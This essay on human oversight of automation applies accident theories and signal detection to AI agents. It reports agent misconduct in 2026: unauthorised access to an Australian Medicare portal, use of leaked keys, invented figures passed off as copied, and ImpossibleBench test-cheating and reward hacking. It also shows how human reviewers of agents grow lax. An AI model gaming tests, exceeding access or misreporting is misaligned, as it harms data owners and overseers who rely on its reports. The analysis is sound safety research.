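Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice from the machine, as Meta's employee did.

Experiments by Victor Riley, which Gawron also describes, show that people can keep relying on a machine after it has visibly failed. Participants had to classify characters as letters or numbers while correcting the position of a drifting marker, and they could hand the classifying to an automated aid that was right either 50 or 90 per cent of the time. The student participants were not especially trusting, as only 35 per cent used the aid under normal conditions and 50 per cent under high workload. But the proportion using it did not fall after it failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third of them kept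 using the aid throughout the period in which it was failing, which suggests that the bias is common but not universal.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) combined the research on complacency and automation bias into one model centred on attention. The model starts with a person's tendency to rely on the machine, which depends on the person's traits and attitudes and on how reliable and consistent the machine has been. Whether this tendency affects behaviour depends on the situation, especially on how much other work competes for attention. When it does affect behaviour, the person looks at the underlying information less often, or looks at it without taking it in.

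Usually this causes no apparent harm, because the machine is usually right. The person has saved some effort, so their tendency to rely on the machine grows. If the machine then fails, the person makes an omission or commission error, and if they discover the error, they may check more carefully for a time. The model therefore has two feedback loops, one that reduces checking and one that increases it. With a reliable machine, the operator goes through the first loop thousands of times and the second perhaps once, possibly too late for it to be useful.

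Some operators never learn from experience that the machine can fail. Wickens gives the example of a failure that occurs 0.1 per cent of the time across all users and that a typical user never encounters. For that user, the machine's record looks the same as that of a machine that cannot fail. A warning describes the failure, but the user has only seen the machine work, and Wickens points to research showing that people learn more robustly from experience than from description.

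This helps explain why Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. These findings seriously challenge the view that a firm rule and a competent operator are enough. The finding about teams also means that a second reviewer adds less protection than one might expect, because both people may rely on the same machine and miss a problem it fails to flag, which is a small-scale common-cause failure.

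The conclusion about training applies to practice with a machine that works, which gives people more of the experience that made them complacent. Wickens recommends exposing trainees to a failure before they encounter one at work. That would change what they expect from the machine, which telling them to be careful does not do.

### Bainbridge's ironies

An operator can also be awake and looking at the right display, and still be unable to help. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing mainly on industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. By an irony she meant a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. Her central example is the designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to eliminate them. The designer automates everything that is easy to automate and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer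 could not work out how to automate, so the supposedly unreliable person ends up with the hardest part of the job.

Part of that job is monitoring. Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect rare abnormalities. But someone has to notice when the alarm stops working, and the operator will not watch an alarm that has worked for years any better than the plant itself. Managers sometimes try to force attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

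Bainbridge also considered computers that make decisions faster, from more information and by more exact criteria than a person could. The operator cannot check these decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for the computer's decisions. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". The argument is strongest for fast calculations and weaker where a mistake is obvious once someone looks. A person does not need to be a better programmer than a coding agent to see that it should not delete a live database, provided they notice the deletion before it happens.

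Bainbridge also described why it is hard for an operator to take over from automation. People who run a plant by hand have a mental picture of it, made up of predictions and decisions about what it will do next. This picture takes time to build, and she noted that some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The operator of an automated plant may have to act within seconds, with almost no such picture. The automation can make this worse by compensating for a fault as it develops, so that the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

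Experimental evidence supports this part of her argument. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, describes work by Wickens and Kessel, who found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated system. Wickens also cites a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) that he published with Onnasch and others in 2013. In those studies, higher degrees of automation gave better results when the automation worked but worse results when it failed, and people understood less of what was going on. An agent that acts unless a person objects is near the top of Wickens's scale of automation. He lists the loss of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic as a case where people did not understand what the automation was doing when it failed.

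Skills also fade without practice. In Bainbridge's comparison, an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments and it settles quickly, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. An expert who has only monitored for years may have become inexperienced again. When the expert does take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job demands more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people retrieve it well only if they use it often. Bainbridge warned that the first automated plants were depending on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The same could happen to programmers who learn the trade by approving an agent's code, though her paper cannot show that it will.

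She recommended that operators practise at the controls, or in a simulator where that was impractical, but she saw limits to both. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Companies also tend to train operators to follow procedures but rely on them to improvise when the procedures do not cover the situation. The most successful systems may need the most expensive training, because their operators get so little experience on the job.

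Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply this reasoning to the field itself, arguing that its usual remedies (training, procedures, design and more automation) can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that blaming the design settles what to do next. For example, an extra alarm meant to help an inattentive operator may itself sound falsely or stop working. The challenge does not justify blaming operators, however, because telling them to be more careful is also a remedy, and the one with the weakest evidence.

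### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions about uncertain signals, gives a more exact account of what goes wrong. If a signal is present, the person watching for it either reports it (a hit) or misses it. If there is no signal, the person either correctly reports nothing or raises a false alarm.

How often each outcome occurs depends on the person's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell signals from everything else, and their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before raising the alarm. A stricter criterion produces fewer false alarms and more misses, even if the person's eyesight, knowledge and concentration are unchanged. A fall in hits, such as Mackworth observed, could therefore come from lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion, and one cannot tell which by counting hits alone.

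In an invented example, a reviewer sees 1,000 actions by an AI agent each working day, of which 2 are harmful. An eight-hour day allows about 29 seconds for each action. At first, the reviewer flags 90 per cent of the harmful actions and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Both rates would be respectable for work done this quickly.

On an average day, the reviewer flags 1.8 of the 2 harmful actions and 49.9 of the 998 harmless ones. Of these 51.7 flags, only about 3.5 per cent are for harmful actions. The reviewer is wrong about 28 times for each time they are right, because harmless actions are so much more numerous that even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

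Detection could fall to 50 per cent for either of two reasons. A tired reviewer may lose sensitivity and go on raising just as many false alarms. Or a reviewer who is as sharp as ever may adopt a stricter criterion. The standard measure of sensitivity, called d′, shows what the stricter criterion would do:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit rate of 90 per cent gives 1.28 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent gives −1.64, so d′ is about 2.93. A hit rate of 50 per cent gives zero, so for d′ to stay at 2.93 the false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.17 per cent, or fewer than two false alarms a day.

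| Invented reviewer | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are harmful | Harmful actions missed in 250 days | Decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 49.9 | 3.5% | 50 | 95.0% |
| Tired: 50% detection, 5% false alarms | 49.9 | 2.0% | 250 | 94.9% |
| Stricter criterion: 50% detection, 0.17% false alarms | 1.7 | 37% | 250 | 99.7% |
| Approves everything | 0 | none flagged | 500 | 99.8% |

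The fall to 50 per cent is an assumption rather than a laboratory result, but the direction of the incentives does not depend on it. Over 250 working days, the fall raises the number of missed harmful actions from 50 to 250. Yet the reviewer with the stricter criterion makes far fewer total mistakes than the careful reviewer did at the start, and a reviewer who approves everything makes the fewest. A manager who measured accuracy, or counted complaints about needless delays, would therefore see an improvement as the reviewer stopped catching harmful actions.

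Experience also makes approving doubtful actions seem sensible to the reviewer. Almost every flag leads to an interruption and an explanation, and the flagged action turns out to be harmless. If each flag took ten minutes to investigate, flags alone would take up more than the eight-hour day. A harmful action approved by mistake looks the same as a correct approval until its effects appear, possibly weeks later and in another department. The reviewer therefore gets immediate feedback for being too cautious and little or none for being too lax.

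The arithmetic is the same if software raises the flags and a person decides which to act on. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, write that people commonly neglect automation because of false alarms, and that false alarms often occur because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is when they trade off false alarms against misses. In the invented example, a monitor with 90 per cent detection would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.18 per cent for even half of its flags to be right. Wickens calls the resulting loss of trust the "cry wolf" effect.

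One can reasonably argue that the reviewer is right to relax, and that much of what researchers call complacency is a rational use of attention. Attention is limited, so a person who constantly checks a very reliable machine neglects something else. Light checking will sometimes miss a failure, but so will any policy short of constant watching, and a miss does not prove that the policy was bad.

Whether the stricter criterion is rational depends on how much harm a missed action does. In the example, it prevents about 48 false alarms a day but lets through 0.8 more harmful actions, so it is worthwhile only if one harmful action does less damage than about 60 false alarms. That is probably true of a badly named file, but not of the deletion of a customer's records. A reviewer who relaxes in the second case is checking less than the risk warrants, which is complacency in the proper sense.

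But the reviewer is poorly placed to make this calculation, because misses mostly go unnoticed and the reviewer cannot easily tell how common harmful actions are. The reviewer also has to deal with the interruptions, while the loss from a harmful action falls mainly on the employer or its customers. Relaxing can therefore be a reasonable choice for the reviewer even when it is bad for everybody who depends on the reviewer's work. The reviewer usually cannot change this trade-off, but it can be changed by the people who set the number of actions to review, the threshold for an alarm and the time allowed for each decision.

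## The view that the organisation is the main cause

The people who set a reviewer's workload or an alarm's threshold answer to managers, compete with other teams for money and work towards a launch date. Those who hold the organisation mainly responsible for accidents therefore think an investigation should not stop at the operator or the designer. If a company dismisses a careless operator but keeps the conditions that encouraged the carelessness, the next operator will probably be careless too.

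Much about the Tempe crash supports this view. According to Macrae, Uber's operators and other staff could not halt testing when they saw a safety problem. Uber could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests, and some drivers reportedly felt pressure to cover as many miles as possible. Vasquez was responsible for looking at her phone, but she had no say in how Uber ran its testing.

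### How organisations come to have accidents

The British sociologist Barry Turner developed his theory of disasters from official inquiry reports. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) he argued that a disaster has an incubation period, often lasting years, in which events that contradict an organisation's beliefs about its hazards accumulate without anyone connecting them. One of his cases was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966, killing 144 people. Local people had complained about the heap, but the National Coal Board did not take them seriously. Turner found that organisations often dismissed complaints from outsiders.

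Whereas Turner described organisations that overlook their warnings, the American sociologist Diane Vaughan described one that studied its warnings closely and came to accept them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she examined the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had recorded damage to the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a rule breach because no harm has yet followed from it.

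On the night before the launch, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the cold could make the seals fail. NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe, but by then the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. In Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts her account with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers break a safety rule after weighing the costs and benefits.

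The shuttle programme's 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. If every launch had carried a 12 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 5 per cent (0.88²⁴). The record was therefore too short to rule out with confidence a risk that no manager would have accepted. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reported that NASA's managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

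Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, described in a 1997 article how an organisation can drift towards an accident without any warnings. In his model, people at work can move freely within three limits, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or accidents happen. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and staff try to avoid exhaustion, and both efforts move the work towards the third limit, which is the hardest to see. One of his examples was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The people who designed the ship, those who planned its timetable and those who ran it had each adapted sensibly to their own pressures, but nobody could see the combined effect of the changes.

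James Reason, who distinguished active failures from latent conditions, compared layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens only when the holes line up. This is partly a matter of chance, but an organisation can make it much more likely. For example, cutting the budget for training, maintenance and supervision can act as a common-cause failure, weakening several layers at once.

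Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents can happen when no part has failed. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its software probably registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as their designers had specified. Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. An investigator lists the limits that a system must stay within and identifies who or what enforces each one, from the software up to the regulator. The investigator then checks whether each controller has an accurate picture of what it controls.

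In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the structure of some systems means they will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run them. These systems have complex interactions, so small failures combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators cannot quickly understand. They also have tight coupling, so steps follow one another too fast, and with too little slack, for anyone to work out what is wrong. People can usually cope with either feature alone. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department rarely seriously harms another within minutes. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are common.

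These theories overlap, but they can lead to opposite advice. Followers of Reason usually want to repair a weak layer or add another. Perrow warned that an extra safety device also adds complexity and can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Leveson would first ask which limit the new device enforces and whether it will get the information it needs.

### Can good management make a dangerous system safe?

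The main opposition to Perrow's claim came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. In the 1980s they began to study organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, among them US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. Other scholars joined them, and the group became known as the high-reliability school.

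Perrow thought that complex, tightly coupled systems made contradictory demands, because they need people on the spot who can improvise but also need people to carry out central orders without delay. The Berkeley researchers reported that aircraft carrier crews managed both. In routine work the crews followed rank and procedure. When things moved fast, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even junior sailors could stop a landing if they saw danger on the deck. The crews also trained constantly and treated small errors as warnings.

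This is good evidence that such organisations exist, but weaker evidence of what makes them safe. The researchers chose them for their safety records and did not compare them with similar organisations that had the same habits but failed. Carriers also have large crews and funding that few companies would match for safety.

Perrow's main case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave contradictory readings, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water. Barkett and colleagues add that the staff had dealt informally with minor faults for years. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also misread the situation at first. An engineer at the company that had built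 both reactors urged colleagues to send out new instructions, but Three Mile Island had not received any by the time of the accident. The earlier incident weakens Perrow's reading, because it makes the accident look less like an unforeseeable combination of faults and more like the end of one of Turner's incubation periods.

The political scientist Scott Sagan gave Perrow better support in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which tested both theories on the US military's handling of nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. The connected alarm at Volk Field, Wisconsin, had been wired incorrectly and gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway and flashing his lights. A safety device had nearly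 caused a disaster, as Perrow would expect. But a person on the spot prevented it, and no American nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, so the high-reliability school can also cite the incident.

Each side can also explain away evidence against it. Perrow's supporters can say that any safe organisation has not had its accident yet, and the high-reliability school can stop calling an organisation highly reliable once it fails. But the two claims are compatible, because good management may make accidents much rarer without making them impossible. The high-reliability school has the better case on how often accidents happen, which matters most to anyone deciding how to run a hazardous system.

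Tight coupling in software is also partly a choice. An AI agent that can delete a live database in seconds is tightly coupled to the business that depends on it. The company can loosen the coupling without changing the agent by waiting a day before making any deletion permanent.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

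The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of the organisational causes. The committee's majority staff wrote it, so it is a political document as well as an investigation. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five main factors the committee's report identified: production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, conflicted representation, and Boeing's influence over how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversaw it.

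Boeing was losing ground to a new Airbus model and chose to modify the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The larger new engines changed how the aircraft handled, and the MCAS software was meant to compensate. At first it acted only in rare conditions at high speed, and could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Barkett and colleagues point out that each change was assessed as acceptable. Rasmussen's account explains this best, because the commercial pressure was constant and always in the same direction. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the new model without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training.

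The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to the House Transportation Committee (2020), this contradicted long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement. The early version of MCAS also required a high g-force reading before it would act. Boeing removed this check when it extended the software to lower speeds, a change that also made MCAS stronger. Reason's theory fits this well, because the missing check was a latent condition that one bad sensor was enough to trigger. Perrow's theory of accidents in which several failures combine unexpectedly fits badly, since he treated accidents that follow predictably from one failed part as a separate kind.

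Boeing relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, although it had left MCAS out of their manuals. Business Jet Traveler lists faulty assumptions about response times among the committee's criticisms. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing kept the assumption despite having this evidence years before the first crash, which is close to what Turner described.

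**Certification by the maker.** Boeing employees acting for the FAA did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers who raised concerns. Leveson's approach is more useful here than the idea of normalised deviance, because Congress had authorised the delegation and it is hard to call that deviance. The FAA was supposed to control Boeing, but it relied largely on Boeing for information about the aircraft, and some FAA engineers did not know how much stronger MCAS had become. A regulator in that position can follow every procedure and still fail to enforce the limit.

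Vaughan's theory of normalised deviance seems to fit the months between the 737 MAX crashes only loosely, although Barkett and colleagues apply it to the case. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing left the software unchanged. The agency warned pilots and allowed flights to continue while Boeing worked on a correction. This calculated bet that a second crash would not come first resembles the amoral calculator more than the sincere belief Vaughan found at NASA.

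The operators can also be seen as a cause. The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew flying the same aircraft had the same fault and survived. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, helped them find the switches that cut off the stabiliser's electric motor. A crash was therefore not inevitable once MCAS misfired. But a safety plan that depends on an extra pilot happening to be aboard is a poor one, and the earlier crew's written report left out much of what the next crew needed to know.

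### Four mechanisms in AI laboratories

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. They take four mechanisms from the study of earlier disasters and find each in the leading laboratories. They document some of this and infer the rest from the laboratories' resemblance to NASA, Three Mile Island and Boeing.

| Mechanism | What the paper documents | What it infers by analogy |
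|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Laboratories compete for customers, and governments treat AI as a matter of national security | People who argue for caution must now prove their case, as at NASA |
| False assurance from past success | Companies treat benchmark results as evidence of safety, though benchmarks have missed worrying behaviour | Each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
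| Information that does not reach decision-makers | Safety researchers have left and said publicly that products took priority | Warnings inside the laboratories fail to reach the people with authority to act |
| Weakened outside oversight | Companies define, run and enforce their own safety policies and evaluations | This has the same effect as Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft |

The argument about oversight is the strongest because it depends least on analogy. Anyone can read the companies' policies and see who enforces them. "Weakened" may still be the wrong word, since AI companies have never had a regulator as independent as the FAA once was.

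The claim about the burden of proof is the most important and has the least support. Vaughan could draw on testimony about a particular meeting and years of engineering records to show that NASA had reversed the burden of proof. Barkett and colleagues rely on general writing about competition in AI, including a book from 2014 and a theoretical model from 2016, and cite no comparable record of a release decision inside a laboratory. The departures are better evidence of what happened inside the laboratories, but people who leave in protest are not a representative sample of the staff.

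Normalisation of deviance also requires a standard to deviate from. NASA had a specification for its seals, and the damage to them violated it. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no mature standard of this kind, so industry practice becomes the baseline. This may well be dangerous, but it is a different problem, because an investigator cannot show that a company has drifted from a standard it never had.

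They acknowledge most of these limits. They write that they have no "smoking gun", and that the departures and the revisions of safety policies would also fit companies learning under difficult conditions. They also concede that AI companies are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, though they doubt that awareness is enough. The one recent incident they cite is the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The warnings that OpenAI missed are better evidence of organisational failure than the agents getting out.

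### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI incident a month earlier left a fuller administrative record. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent OpenAI was using internally entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the agent's task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It had trouble getting the figures, took unauthorised actions, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

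OpenAI did not notice the Medicare incident for almost two months. The Hugging Face intrusion led it to review its earlier training and evaluation runs, and its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, the team emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

The agency's response was slow too. Its staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* notes that the agency had also failed to detect the intrusion in June and that the portal was an old system.

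On 28 September OpenAI apologised, admitting in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have responded better. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it was better to give partial information early.

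The account that followed the wait was still incomplete. According to the September email, OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. Anews reports that by the time of the apology, OpenAI was saying that the agent had accessed credentials. Ministers had therefore relied on an incorrect reassurance for several days.

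The late email was clearly poor administration, but it did not cause the intrusion, which was over before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. The delay left a known weakness open for nearly five weeks, from OpenAI's internal record of it to the portal's closure, and other intruders could have used it in that time. The organisational failure relevant to the intrusion itself came earlier, when OpenAI ran an agent with internet access without monitoring that caught what it did. The company has since added network restrictions and monitoring. It has also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, which makes it hard to blame one careless employee. In November the Australian government said it would make such reports compulsory, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*.

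### Organisations with the same traits that do not fail

Most of the evidence for these theories comes from organisations that had already failed. Turner read inquiry reports, Vaughan studied a space shuttle disaster, and Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Nearly every company has deadlines, tight budgets and managers who don't hear about every problem. If most companies with these traits never have a disaster, finding the traits after a disaster explains much less about its cause than it seems to.

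Suppose 1,000 companies do hazardous work, ten have disasters, and all ten have the traits. If only 50 of the 1,000 have the traits, a company with them has a one in five chance of disaster, and an inspector should act at once. If 900 have them, the chance is one in 90, barely worse than the overall rate of one in 100. Case studies of the ten disasters would be the same in both cases. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in every industry it covered, from healthcare to rail. They take this as support for the theory, but a trait found everywhere does little to show which organisations are in danger.

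Defenders of this view can reply that a cause need not produce its effect every time. Smoking causes lung cancer, even though most smokers never get it. This is right, but researchers established the link by counting the smokers who stayed well and comparing smokers with non-smokers. Few people have made the equivalent comparison for organisations and disasters. There is more research on ordinary workplace injuries, but it only partly supports the view. In 2010 the psychologist Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined earlier studies of safety climate, meaning employees' shared sense of how much their employer values safety. They found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries. Some of the organisational problems that appear to cause accidents may therefore result from them.

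The defender has a better reply for individual accidents. No rate is needed to show that Boeing removed a condition that would have restrained MCAS, or that the manufacturer's warning from Davis-Besse did not reach Three Mile Island. Investigators can use documents and testimony to trace the path from a decision to an accident, then apply the counterfactual test to that decision. A later NASA accident also closely resembled Vaughan's case. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged a wing. Its managers had grown used to foam strikes on earlier flights that landed safely.

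The organisational view is strong when it explains a particular accident from good records, but weak when it predicts one from a list of traits. The diagnosis of AI laboratories is mostly a prediction of this sort. Barkett and colleagues propose a way to test it without waiting for a catastrophe. If the laboratories are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new information about risk. If they are normalising deviance, the policies should become more permissive, and the changes should follow competitors' moves. The revision histories are public, so researchers could code the changes and compare their dates with both kinds of event.

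## The view that the machine's own conduct is a cause

An organisation can leave a gap in its controls for years without an accident, and whether one happens depends partly on the machine it is running. Supporters of a fourth view accept that people leave these gaps, but argue that a capable AI agent finds them because it looks for a way to finish its task. The other three views mostly treat the machine as equipment that works or breaks, a description that supporters of the fourth view think no longer fits AI agents.

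The faulty sensors on the Boeing 737 MAX were passive components that would have given the same wrong readings whether or not the software relied on one sensor at a time. For parts like this, engineers can multiply the failure rates of independent defence layers, assuming that the hazards do not depend on the layers. An agent that tries another route when one is closed breaks this assumption, because each attempt depends on what stopped the last one. Its attempts therefore tend towards whatever the layers fail to cover.

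Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that optimisation can lead a system to cause harm without malice, since it may select whatever actions improve its chance of completing a task. They call the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can prevent the capability–control gap. Nobody can measure the two on a common scale, and they warn that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate. Still, the idea explains how a lapse can become more dangerous even if the lapse itself does not change. For example, a password left on a public web page does no harm while the company's model cannot find or use it, but it becomes a risk when the company installs a model that can.

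*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies criminology to the AI incidents of 2026 and describes a case of this kind. In May, OpenAI was training a model on a task that required earnings data for certain counties. When ordinary retrieval failed, the model searched for access keys that other people had leaked, and used one. It still could not get the data, so it supplied nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart. A less capable model would probably have given up or invented the figures straight away, and the leaked key would have remained a latent condition.

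### The same lapse with different models

The counterfactual test of this view keeps the human lapse the same and changes the model. Anthropic did roughly this after its models had reached real systems during security tests. When it repeated the tests, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80 per cent of runs and newer models in about 30 per cent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested several models with some safeguards deliberately turned off. Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35. Mythos 5 therefore took about seven times as many per run, but one run could contain several actions, so the ratio is much less certain than it looks.

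If the rate falls from 80 to 30 per cent when only the model changes, the model affects the rate. The human lapse still matters, because 30 per cent is far from zero. The figures also suggest that a model's inclination to use a gap can fall without its ability falling, since newer models are not usually less able than older ones. A more able model makes a gap more dangerous only if it is also inclined to use it.

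In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often coding agents break their instructions to pass tests. They altered the automatic tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, then told the agents to put the instructions first and not to change the tests. An agent could therefore pass only by disobeying. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of one set of tasks drawn from real software projects, but on only 2.9 per cent of a comparable set of short programming puzzles. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

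They then changed the conditions that people control. These cheating rates are for tasks where one test contradicted another:

| Change | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions, short puzzles | 92% to 1% | over 85% to 33% | |
| Strict instead of loose instructions, real software | 66% to 54% | | 55% to 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person, real software | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% | much smaller fall |

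With loose instructions on the puzzles, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated most of the time. Under strict instructions, GPT-5 cheated 1 per cent of the time and o3 33 per cent. The loose instructions hid this difference between the models, so a lapse of this kind does not always separate good models from bad ones. The causes interact, which is another reason not to assign one percentage of an accident to the machine and the rest to the people.

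The experiment also supports the claim that agents find other methods when one is blocked. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but agents still cheated in other ways, such as writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but worsened performance on legitimate tasks.

These tasks have no permitted solution by design, so the rates do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Passing a faulty test by a trick is also much less serious than breaking into someone else's computer. The study is better evidence of how models differ and what changes their behaviour than of how much harm to expect.

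### How training can produce overreach

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and an algorithm makes the steps that led to a high score more likely in future. The score is a proxy for what the developer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises this proxy while degrading or bypassing the real objective. For example, if the score depends only on whether a program passes its tests, a model that tampers with the tests can score as high as one that fixes the program.

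Tasks with no permitted solution make the problem worse. Suppose a model attempts such a task eight times. Seven attempts are honest and score 0, and one uses a forbidden shortcut and scores 1. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the shortcut has an advantage of about 2.65 and each honest attempt about −0.38. Training makes the shortcut more likely and the honest approach less likely. If all eight attempts are honest, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. A model may therefore behave well for much of its training, then change quickly once it finds the shortcut in a single attempt.

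Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this with the sociologist Robert Merton's 1938 theory, in which people who are pressed towards a goal but lack legitimate means of reaching it substitute means of their own. They concede that reward hacking explains several of the incidents at least as well. But Merton's theory also points to a place to intervene, where the permitted route closes. A developer can give the agent credit for reporting that a task cannot be done, and OpenAI now rewards safe stopping. A blocked route does not fully explain the behaviour, however, because although faulty instructions left some of the agents in AISI's tests without a permitted solution, others with correct instructions behaved the same way.

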